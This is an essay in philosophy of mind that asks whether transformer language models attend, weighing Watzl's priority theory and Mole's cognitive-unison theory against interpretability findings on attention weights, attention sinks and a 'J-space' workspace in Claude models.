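If Watzl is right, nobody can be conscious without attending. *Consciousness Without Attention* (Jennings 2015) offers a counterexample. Jennings finds the evidence inconclusive for the cases other philosophers and psychologists had suggested, such as taking in the gist of a scene. She thinks a better case is "conscious entrainment", a form of consciousness that accompanies skilled behaviour and can occur without attention. In *Attention, Consciousness, and Habitual Behavior* (Jennings 2020), she adds that attention is necessary for conscious perception,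 so she rejects only the claim that every form of consciousness needs it.

A racing driver late in a long practice session might take each corner almost perfectly without picking out the kerb, the gears or the car ahead. The driving feels to her more like something that is happening than something she is directing. She is clearly conscious, so if she is not attending to anything, consciousness doesn't require attention.

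Watzl could reply that her attention is spread evenly, in a flat ordering. He says that some people report something like this in meditation.

This reply could explain away almost any case. If something stands out for the driver, she has an uneven ordering, and if nothing does, she has a flat one. Watzl needs to say what would count as having no ordering at all, or the claim becomes empty. He does say that the notion of attention applies only to creatures capable of uneven orderings. The driver passes this test, since a warning light would probably catch her attention. But that shows only that she *can* attend, and Jennings is asking whether she is attending now.

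So it matters whether Watzl's claim is about minds or about single experiences. According to Silins, Watzl's book concludes that there can't be a conscious mind without attention. Jennings's case is compatible with this, because the driver attends to many things before and after the session. But Watzl also says that any mental event is conscious partly because it is part of attending. If the driver isn't regulating her priorities during the lap, she would be a counterexample to that. Watzl can say that she is regulating them, since he counts attending as something people do even when they have no control over it. Jennings's description of skilled behaviour doesn't refute him, but his theory gives us no independent way to check that the driver is attending.

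### Three claims about attention and consciousness

People can confuse three claims about attention and consciousness. The first is that consciousness requires attention. The second is that attention requires consciousness, so that nothing can attend without having experiences. The third is that conscious attention has a distinctive structure of centre and periphery. Someone could accept the third and reject the other two by saying that attention shapes experience when both are present but that each can occur without the other.

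Watzl holds that consciousness requires attention and that conscious attention has this structure, but he doesn't hold that attention requires consciousness. When a reader asked whether anything with a priority structure, perhaps even a self-driving car, must be conscious, Watzl answered that it need not be. He said experiments by Robert Kentridge and colleagues had convinced him that there is probably unconscious attention. In 1999 they reported attention without awareness in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see.

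Blindsight alone doesn't show that a wholly unconscious system could attend. The patient is conscious, and the unconscious states might have their priority only because they belong to the same mind as conscious ones. Watzl goes further when he discusses self-driving cars. He thinks today's cars probably don't attend, because their states aren't "genuinely psychological", but he says that cars could one day attend, and might do so unconsciously.

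This is consistent with Watzl's view that people know the priority relation from their own experience. He compares this to learning what an oval is by seeing one, when there can still be ovals that nobody can see. Silins suspects that unconscious attention stretches the idea of prioritising too far. The comparison is also imperfect, because we can define an oval by its geometry and then recognise one we can't see, but we can recognise unconscious priority only by its effects.

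### Asking about a system that may not be conscious

If priority needs only mental states, we can look for a priority structure in a machine by studying how it works and behaves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites evidence of a structure of this general kind in a language model, a limited workspace whose contents are widely available to the rest of the model. But if priority needs experience, such evidence can't settle whether a machine attends until we know whether it is conscious.

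Watzl's texts support the functional approach, but they require the ordered states to be mental, and some philosophers think mental states must be connected to consciousness. John Searle, for example, argued that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Someone who agrees with Searle can't postpone the question of consciousness, even if they accept Watzl's whole account of priority.

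If consciousness requires attention, as Watzl holds, then a system without a priority structure isn't conscious. Finding a priority structure doesn't show that a system is conscious. But Watzl says that evidence of real attention would also be evidence of consciousness, though other evidence could outweigh it.

How strong that evidence would be depends on how often systems attend without being conscious. Let C mean that a system is conscious and A that it attends. If every conscious system attends, Bayes's theorem gives:

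P(C | A) = P(C) ÷ [P(C) + P(A | not C) × (1 − P(C))]

Suppose you are 10% confident that a machine is conscious, and you then become certain that it attends. If you think half of all unconscious machines like it would attend too, your confidence should rise only to about 18%. If you think just one in twenty would, it should rise to about 69%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If Jennings is right that some conscious states occur without attention, then attention is slightly weaker evidence of consciousness, and its absence at a given moment no longer rules out consciousness at that moment.

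### Conscious but inattentive

Mole's condition for attention, cognitive unison, doesn't mention experience, and he thinks people are often conscious of things without attending to them. The proofreader, for instance, could smell coffee all morning without attending to it.

Watzl can agree that she isn't attending to the smell of coffee, because it is at the fringe of her experience. But he thinks the smell is part of the structure that her attention creates, whereas for Mole it usually has nothing to do with how she is attending. They disagree more clearly about James's person who can't start getting dressed. On Mole's account, that person isn't attending, because they have no task. Watzl has to say that they are attending, because they are conscious, though perhaps with an almost flat ordering that they do very little to control.

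If we learned that a machine was conscious, Watzl would conclude that it attends, but Mole would still need to know what it was doing and whether anything was distracting it. Neither theory would rule out attention if we learned that the machine was not conscious. Mole explains understanding as a capacity to deal with variations on a task, which we can test for without knowing whether the machine experiences anything. This is a reply to the objection that a machine needs consciousness to understand what it is doing, which would bring experience into Mole's theory indirectly.

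## One attention operation in a transformer

A single attention operation is the smallest part of a language model that anyone might call attention, and we can describe it exactly. It adds information from some tokens to the list of numbers representing another token.

### Queries, keys and values

The operation starts by using tables of numbers set during training to turn each token's list into three new lists, called its query, key and value. People often compare a query to a question, a key to the label on something that might answer it, and a value to the answer. The comparison helps in remembering which is which, but all three are just lists of numbers.

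If Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, containing the queries, keys and values, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For one token, it works like this:

1. Multiply the token's query by each token's key, number by number, and add up the results. This gives every token a score, which is higher when its key matches the query better.
2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, which make training less stable.
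3. Apply softmax, which means raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and add up to 1.
4. Multiply each token's value by its weight, and add up the results.

In a model that writes text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

Suppose the text is "small brown dog", each word is one token, and the operation is updating "dog". Let the scaled scores be 2 for "small", 1 for "brown" and 0 for "dog". Since e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials sum to about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

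A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own tables. If a second head gives the same tokens scores of 0, 1 and 2, its weights are the first head's in reverse order.

| | small | brown | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Second head | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Average of the two | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| First head counted four times as heavily | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

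If we average the two heads' weights, "small" and "dog" tie for first place, although neither head gives them equal weight. If we count the first head four times as heavily as the second, "small" comes first and "dog" last. The model combines the heads' outputs, not their weights, using another table learned in training. So the model as a whole has no obvious single ordering of the three tokens.

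### The case for calling it attention

The operation does several things that people expect of attention. It gives some tokens more weight than others, and because the weights add up to 1, giving one token more leaves less for the others. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) compares this to following one conversation in a noisy room. The weights also depend on context, so the same token can get a high weight from one query and a low weight from another.

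They often favour what is relevant, too. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" when a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The researchers found that certain heads were matching features, which are patterns of activity that they can label with a meaning, for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from the keys those heads used, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

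Tait, Bensemann and Wang (2024), in *Is GPT-4 conscious?*, take the name "attention" literally. They assess GPT-4 against nine conditions for consciousness, one of which is attention. They conclude that GPT-4 isn't conscious as it stands, but that its attention heads let it meet the attention condition "as ably as humans do". They add that GPT-3 has 96 heads and can therefore attend to 96 parts of its surroundings at once, while people can attend to only two to four.

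That comparison doesn't work, because a head computes a separate set of weights over all available tokens for each token it updates, rather than picking out one part of a text. Several heads can also give high weight to the same token. Tait and colleagues also set a very low standard, since they say a system needs only a way to discriminate information so that it can attend to some of it and process it further. Wu's gum ball sorter discriminates and selects, so only the words "attend to" could exclude it, and their meaning is what we are trying to understand.

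### Shalizi's complaint about the name

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that calling the operation attention is "at best a joke". In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), he points out that it is a form of kernel smoothing, a technique that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964. For example, you could estimate the price of a house by averaging the prices of a thousand houses already sold, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. Nobody would say that this calculation attends to houses, but it has the same parts as the transformer's operation. The new house is the query, the sold houses are the keys, and their prices are the values.

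Shalizi mentions two ways the operation differs from human attention. It gives some weight to every item instead of selecting among them, and its weights depend only on how similar the query is to each key, whereas what people attend to depends on their current state.

The first difference isn't decisive. Treisman proposed in 1964 that people weaken unattended input without blocking it completely, and in Watzl's theory low-priority states are still part of the ordering. Some models do ignore every token beyond a certain distance, but that hardly makes them better candidates for having attention.

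The second difference is smaller than it sounds, because training determines what counts as similar. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tends to match a country with cities that are *not* in it. The paper tests the head on 185 generated sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country although one is foreign. When updating the country's name, the head gave the foreign city more weight than any other city 98% of the time. The lists this head receives for countries resemble those for their own cities, and the head reverses the relationship. Queries also come from lists that earlier layers have revised, so they can reflect the text so far, including any instructions.

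Shalizi is right about the name, but he is also impressed by what people have achieved with kernel smoothing. Calling the operation kernel smoothing therefore doesn't show that a model containing it can do very little.

### Comparisons with human attention

Capacity is one of three differences that Zhao and colleagues list between human attention and the operation. In a well-known 1999 experiment, half of the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A transformer, by contrast, can process all its tokens in parallel. Models can still leave out important things, but *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) attributes this to how a task affects what a model reports, since transformers lack the capacity limit that causes such blindness in people. This difference matters little for Mole or Watzl, because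 neither defines attention by a shortage of capacity.

Attention is also controlled differently in people and transformers. People's goals direct their attention, and so do striking things around them. In a transformer, training sets the tables, but the operation computes new weights for every text. For example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that favour correct answers in general, and favour them more strongly when the text calls for an answer to a multiple-choice question. Zhao and colleagues' claim that the weights depend entirely on what the transformer learned in training is therefore misleading. A better description of the difference, from *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), is that top-down attention in the brain involves signals from higher regions that adjust processing in sensory areas, whereas transformers have no such separation.

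The last difference is intention. Zhao and colleagues say that people direct their attention according to their beliefs and goals, while transformers have no inherent cognitive states. That is reasonable as a claim about one attention operation, but people dispute whether whole models have such states, and the attention formula can't settle that question.

Attention may not even be the closest human comparison. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), which uses transformers to predict how long people take to read each word, likens the operation to using a cue to retrieve something from memory. If resembling a human process were enough, we could just as well call the operation remembering.

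### What the weights explain

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights show what a model is attending to. If they do, we might expect the tokens with the highest weights to affect its output most. But that year Jain and Wallace reported that changing the weights in text classifiers often had little effect on their predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights might still explain something.

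The formula shows one reason for doubt, which is that a token's effect depends on its value as well as its weight. In the first head of our example, suppose each value is a single number: 0.1 for "small", 2 for "brown" and 1 for "dog". Then "brown" supplies about three-quarters of the output and "small" about a tenth, although "small" has by far the highest weight. Real values are long lists, so they can also point in different directions and partly cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure a token's contribution as

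weight × (size of its value ÷ size of the output) × how closely its value aligns with the output

To test this, they ranked tokens by importance using four measures, then blanked out the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in four language models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Their measure identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weights alone accounted for about 5% of the variation in tokens' contributions. Leaving out the first token raised this to 45%, and combining weight with alignment raised it to 83%.

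The first token matters so much here because it is usually an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks are tokens that get very high weights despite carrying little information, such as the marker for the beginning of a text. Sinks can still be useful. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value towards zero, the model's predictions got worse. They suggest the sink cancels out the combined effect of many tokens that each have a small weight.

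Models that process images also have sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several model families, sinks received 29% to 77% of the weight within an image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's size. On one test of Qwen3-VL-8B, dropping the sinks didn't change any answers. But in Gemma 4, the sinks had values of ordinary size, so a similar pattern of weights did affect the output.

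Researchers can also test the weights by changing them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the weights on punctuation and on words such as "the" and "of" by 16–24%, because earlier work suggested that these tokens help models use context. They found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, and early signs of harm in a larger one. In a fourth model, gains over short distances roughly cancelled losses over longer ones. The evidence is limited because the models were small and the researchers confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart. They also applied the same boost to every head, which could fail even if particular heads matter a great deal.

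The Aunt Sally experiment shows that some do. But Kamath and colleagues say that even there, the model's attention to "Sally" isn't a useful explanation of why it predicted "Sally", since we still need to know why it attended to that token and not another. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes an attempt to build attention weights into established methods of explanation, which is more promising than reading the weights directly. Attention weights help cause a model's output, but a high weight alone doesn't show that a token had much influence.

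### What Mole's account implies

An attention operation has no task and understands nothing, so on Mole's account it isn't a candidate for attention. At most, it is a resource that an agent could use. This is an inference from Mole's conditions. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) discusses both Mole's theory and transformers, but doesn't use the theory to judge whether a transformer attends.

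Mole's argument that feature binding isn't attention depends on evidence about brain damage. The argument that a transformer's attention operation isn't enough for attention is simpler. The operation runs in the same way whether the model is working through a proof or processing random characters. If performing the operation were enough for attention, a transformer could never be inattentive while it was running.

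On Mole's account, attention can't be a particular pattern of weights either, because the same pattern can serve the task in one text and not in another. Luger and colleagues found a head that does three unrelated things. It links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, the parts of a long word, and each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model work out how long a line is. The links between line breaks are useful when the model has to keep its lines to a fixed width, and probably useless when the width doesn't matter. So even if we knew that head's weights exactly, we couldn't tell from them whether the model was attending to its task.

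The same is true even of heads that do something like binding. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces some attention scores to "binding features", which help a model keep track of what goes with what in a text. On Mole's account, this isn't enough for attention, just as visual binding isn't.

So the presence of an attention operation doesn't show whether a system is attending, just as the contraction of a muscle fibre doesn't show whether a person is waving or has a cramp. A whole model might have a task and bring all its relevant resources to it, and some of those resources might be attention operations. A system with no attention operations might also attend by other means. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) leaves room for this by defining attention in terms of what a whole system can do, such as ignoring irrelevant information or noticing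 a change. Those abilities aren't the same as cognitive unison, but they belong to something that could have a task.

### What Watzl's account implies

The weights look more like Watzl's priority structure than like Mole's unison. They depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Tokens with low weights still contribute to the output. A new query can also rank the same tokens differently without changing their keys or values, much as someone can shift their attention without seeing anything different.

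But the weights order token representations, whereas Watzl's relation holds between a subject's mental states. If a language model has thoughts, there is no reason to expect one per token. The information that matters at a token's position may even come from a different token. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the word "a" a weight of 0.87 when updating "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the representation of "a", and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

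There are also far too many orderings. The small model LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 16 × 32 × 100 = 51,200 sets of weights. These can conflict. In our example, the first head puts "small" above "dog" and the second puts "dog" above "small", but by Watzl's definition two states can't each have strict priority over the other. The heads also aren't like disjoint priority systems, which have no priority relations between them, because both heads rank the same items.

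In *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl says that a subject's priority structure will be mirrored by the structure of the processing behind it, and in the discussion below the post he adds that various forms of modulation could implement it. Attention weights modulate how much each value contributes, so they could be part of what implements a priority structure. But it doesn't follow that every ordering in processing mirrors a priority structure. A computer can sort files by date without giving any of its mental states priority, because it may not have any.

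To show that the weights implement a priority structure, researchers would have to do the following.

1. Identify mental states that belong to the model as a whole, and the patterns of activity that carry them. Features are more promising than tokens, but labelling a feature "correct answer" doesn't show that the model believes anything.
2. Find a way to combine the heads, layers and positions into one ordering of those states. It would have to take account of what each head contributes, not just its weights. They would also need independent reasons for choosing it, since different ways of combining just two heads gave different orders.
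3. Show that this ordering does what priority does. If they moved a state up without changing its content, it should have more influence on what the model does across many tasks. The Aunt Sally experiment is a small step in this direction. The researchers changed only what certain heads matched on and left the information those heads could copy as it was, but they looked at a single prediction.
4. Show that the model's own states regulate the ordering. Outside interventions can reveal what the ordering does, but Watzl's theory requires the subject to maintain and change it. That takes time, and a single operation computes its weights once and then it is finished.

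## A language model writing one reply

An attention operation is over in an instant, but a model runs hundreds of passes to write a reply, and each token it writes affects the ones that follow. That gives it time to do something attentively, or to keep changing what has priority. Suppose you paste in a letter and ask a model to list the misprints. The question now is whether the model, without tools or stored notes, pays attention over the whole reply. The conclusions below are inferences from Mole's and Watzl's conditions, not views either has stated.

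### Does the model have a task?

On Mole's account, the model can attend to the proofreading only if proofreading is a task for it, guided by its own understanding. Proofreading could be a task for you without being one for the model, just as a pocket calculator can help with your accounts without understanding them.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think this depends on whether models represent the world and have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, including research on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program, called a probe, could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty,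 with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers altered the activity for one square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. They say the crucial question is whether a model's writing is stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

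Mole may not need an answer to that question. His notion of a task is undemanding, so a model might have a task without a settled system of beliefs and desires. It would still need some state that represents the task and guides the model in doing it. One candidate is a function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a job and gets the model to do it. If you show a model the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", for example, the function vector represents the job of giving opposites. The philosopher Williams has compared these patterns with human intentions. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Williams argues that such states direct what the model does, can be abstract, and can concern text at least ten tokens ahead. They involve less commitment than people's intentions do, because rival options keep some influence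 on what the model writes.

Mole also requires understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models have something like the kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections. At the simplest level, one internal feature connects many appearances of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, under different descriptions and in pictures. When researchers amplified it and asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, the model answered with the bridge. At a higher level, a model links such features into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest level, it replaces memorised facts with a principle. This last step can happen suddenly in training. A model may memorise its examples but do badly on new ones for a long time, then quickly become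 good at those too, while its internal workings become simpler.

An agent shows understanding in Mole's sense by how it deals with alternatives, and a principle is more useful for this than a list of facts. But a model could understand a great deal about bridges and spelling without understanding that it was proofreading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Claude models, provides some evidence that models represent what they are doing. The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity disposes it to write, either now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, although neither word was in the request or the reply. The model seemed to be tracking its progress.

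### The case against

Friedman and Duede think that evidence from inside models is too fragile to show that the models have beliefs, desires or intentions. One problem is that researchers choose the labels. A probe may seem to show that a model represents truth when the model represents something that usually goes with truth, such as what most experts believe. Millière and Buckner describe probes that were trained to recognise true statements but did worse than chance on their negations. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later work has overcome many of these failures.

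People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Belief and acceptance both guide behaviour, so even a probe that worked perfectly could easily fail to distinguish them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model did. Friedman and Duede make a similar point about Williams's finding. A rival option may keep its influence because the model lacks commitment, but people who are firmly committed to a plan also keep a plan B in mind.

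Other sceptics consider it a category error to ascribe attitudes to language models at all. They can point to models that solved advanced mathematics problems but failed on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that fails after a trivial change may have learned the familiar problem without the principle, like the person who learned the proof of Pythagoras's theorem by heart. Many of the failures that Millière and Buckner cite come from papers published in 2023 and 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, but a model that handles those variations could still fail on new ones.

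These objections weaken claims about belief more than they weaken the claim that models have tasks in Mole's sense. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study how models behave across many contexts, which is also how Mole would test for understanding. A researcher could ask the model to leave misspellings in quotations alone, to report only errors that change the meaning, or to say which misprints an ordinary spellchecker would miss. But there is no agreed standard for how well a language model must do to pass the test.

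If coping with a wide range of variations is enough for understanding, a model that copes with them has the task of proofreading your letter. But if having a task also requires the commitment that human intentions involve, the evidence doesn't settle whether the model has one.

### What the model could use

The model's background set contains everything it could use, with understanding, for the proofreading. If we list the set by parts, such as layers and attention heads, no part of an ordinary transformer is ever idle, because every pass runs every layer, whether the request is about misprints or chess. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a small program called a router picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has eight experts and the router picks two, the other six are idle for that token, but idle resources don't break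 unison.

If we counted parts, two models that proofread the letter in much the same way could therefore differ in attention just because engineers had built them differently. Counting parts also doesn't fit what Mole means by a resource. A human proofreader brings her knowledge of spelling, not a particular group of neurons, to bear on a letter with understanding. The model's background set is better described as a set of capacities, which would include knowledge of spelling, the ability to recall how a name was spelled three paragraphs earlier and, if the model writes out its reasoning first, the ability to work through a problem in writing.

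An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests a way to test whether something belongs in the set. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it counts characters to break the lines in the right places. While the model was only doing this, the lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked about the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared even more often, and the model answered "F". The researchers then replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The pattern was the same across eleven passages.

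So the model could use its count for an unfamiliar purpose as well as a routine one. The researchers would have missed this if they had only watched it continue the text. To find out what is in a model's background set, we therefore have to give it reasons to use different things.

### A yes that comes too easily

A human proofreader may have a song in her head, be hungry and hear the phone ring. A language model doesn't get hungry, and nothing happens in it between requests. If no part of it could ever be used for anything except its current task, it would satisfy Mole's negative condition whenever it had a task. It would then count as more attentive than any human proofreader, even if it missed half the misprints.

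We would also answer yes too easily if we described the model's only task as predicting the next token. Everything in a pass contributes to that prediction, so on that description the model could never be distracted. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to do so. Mole has a further reason to reject the description, because prediction seems to be no more a task for the model than digestion is for a physiologist. A model may explain next-token prediction very well, but there is no sign that this understanding guides its predictions.

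Mole could accept that attention comes easily to models, as he thinks it does to children. But if a model couldn't have failed the test, passing it is very weak evidence of attention. We need to know whether a model can do several things at once, and whether those things ever interfere with each other.

### Work that serves the reply and work that competes with it

Models often reach a single answer by several routes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and, in parallel, working out its last digit exactly. According to Millière and Buckner, Othello-GPT seems to predict a move by combining many local rules, some of which conflict. Beckmann and Queloz think that such parallel mechanisms make a model's understanding radically different from ours. But these mechanisms don't break unison, because they all serve the same task.

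The same goes for keeping alternatives open. In 2024, Zheyang Xiong and colleagues gave language models prompts that mixed worked examples of several tasks, so that the right answer to the last item depended on which task it belonged to. The models gave substantial probability to the right answers for several tasks at once. Considering several tasks is sensible when the prompt doesn't settle which one the user wants, but it would be a lapse if the user had already said. The model can still write only one token at a time, and its first token tends to commit it to one task.

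Some parallel work is harder to classify. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses to Gurnee and colleagues. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model recalls facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches the surname. The words that show which fact is needed come later, so recalling both basketball and Chicago is useful preparation. If you had asked about his sport before giving his name, recalling Chicago would serve no purpose and would strictly be a small departure from unison, like a stray thought in a person.

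The clearest evidence of competition comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things, either citrus fruits and farm animals or citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. They measured how often, at tokens where one of the two was among the lens's top ten words, the other was too. They compared this with the rate expected if the two didn't affect each other.

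| What the model had in mind while copying | How often the second was there too | Expected if they didn't affect each other |
|---|---|---|
| Two ideas | 46% | 53% |
| An idea and a calculation | 9% | 29% |

The two ideas overlapped about as often as chance would predict, but the fruit and the calculation rarely overlapped. In one example, fruit appeared in the middle of the word "crookedly", and the answer, seven, appeared at "on". The calculation was also impaired more. Its answer came close to the top of the lens in 95% of trials when the model had only the calculation to do, but in 72% when it also had to think about fruit.

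This resembles Mole's claim that attention alternates between two tasks when they need the same resources. The user had asked for the fruit, so it wasn't a distraction from what the user wanted. But it used resources that the calculation needed, which shows that a model's resources can be busy with something other than a given task.

Unwanted ideas can intrude too. When the researchers didn't mention an idea, it almost never appeared in the lens. When they told models to ignore it while copying, it appeared more often, though less often than when they told models to think about it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear. After a model failed to ignore an idea, the lens sometimes showed the word "damn".

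An intruding idea can sometimes be useful, however. In another experiment, a model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Across 63 items of this kind, the model wrongly gave the implied answer about five times as often when the researchers removed the pattern for that answer from some of the middle layers. Representing France seems to have helped the model avoid saying "France". This kind of benefit is less plausible when the model has to copy a sentence about a painting and ignore the idea of a fruit.

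A model can therefore fall short of unison, so saying that it attends need not be trivial. A model asked to proofread your letter attends to the letter when none of the capacities it could use for the task is occupied with anything else, and attends only partially when something unrelated intrudes. This conclusion depends on the premise that the model's ability to cope with variations amounts to understanding. The experiments don't show how often ordinary replies meet the condition for unison. Finding nothing with the lens wouldn't prove that a reply met it either, since the lens detects only a small part of what goes on in a model.

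### How researchers found the J-space

Watzl's account requires a single ordering of the model's current mental states, but not a task. The weights in a transformer's attention operations are too numerous and conflict too much to supply that ordering directly. The main finding of Gurnee and colleagues is a more promising place to look for it, because it concerns information that much of the model can use.

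Let *h* be the list of numbers for a token in a given layer. The researchers measured how a tiny change to *h* would change the lists in the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They then averaged the results over many tokens in 1,000 texts. If ℓ is the layer, *t* is the position of the token and *t′* is the same position or a later one, this gives

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

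The result, J_ℓ, is a table that translates activity in layer ℓ into its typical effect on the final layer. The researchers combined it with the table the model uses to turn its final lists into token probabilities. This gave them, for each token in the vocabulary, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text, so the lens picks out what the model is ready to put into words if the occasion arises.

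The J-space is the activity that researchers can build by adding a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It has no neurons of its own, and its patterns overlap with everything else in the model. It behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the lens shows mostly noise, and in later layers it mainly shows the next token.

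The J-space doesn't hold much, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any time across all these layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, almost all 80 on the list appeared in the J-space after the model had read only the first few. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items. When the list switched to another category, the old one disappeared within a few words.

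### What happened when researchers changed it

The researchers replaced one pattern in the J-space with another to see how the model's answer changed. When a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contained "spider", although that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that depended on an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

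The model could also use the same content for different purposes. After the researchers replaced France with China, the model answered three different prompts with China's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48, while swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength. The lens may miss how the model represents small numbers.

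To test whether the J-space matters, the researchers split the model's representation of an idea into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it for another idea's put the new idea among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

Much of what the model does hardly depends on the J-space. When the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. In another test, they suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each token. In the strongest version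 of this test, the model got almost no questions right that required a step it didn't write out, but it did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

Anthropic says in its summary that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the result, because the model did much better at maths problems when it could write out the steps. Over a whole reply, a model can write down reasoning that it would otherwise have to keep in its J-space, so an ordering of its mental states might depend partly on the text it has written.

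### What the commentators dispute

Nanda reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and he isn't convinced by every detail of the paper's account.

According to the theory that inspired the research, the human brain has a global workspace, which makes selected information available to many specialised processes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop this theory, see many parallels between that workspace and the J-space. However, information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the first draft of the paper didn't show that this happens in models. Gurnee and colleagues then gave a model inputs that blended two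 country names. The early layers reflected the blend, but by the middle layers the activity usually matched one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited workspace, but doubt that its limits are like ours. They also stress that the brain has loops that keep information active, whereas a single pass through a transformer runs in one direction.

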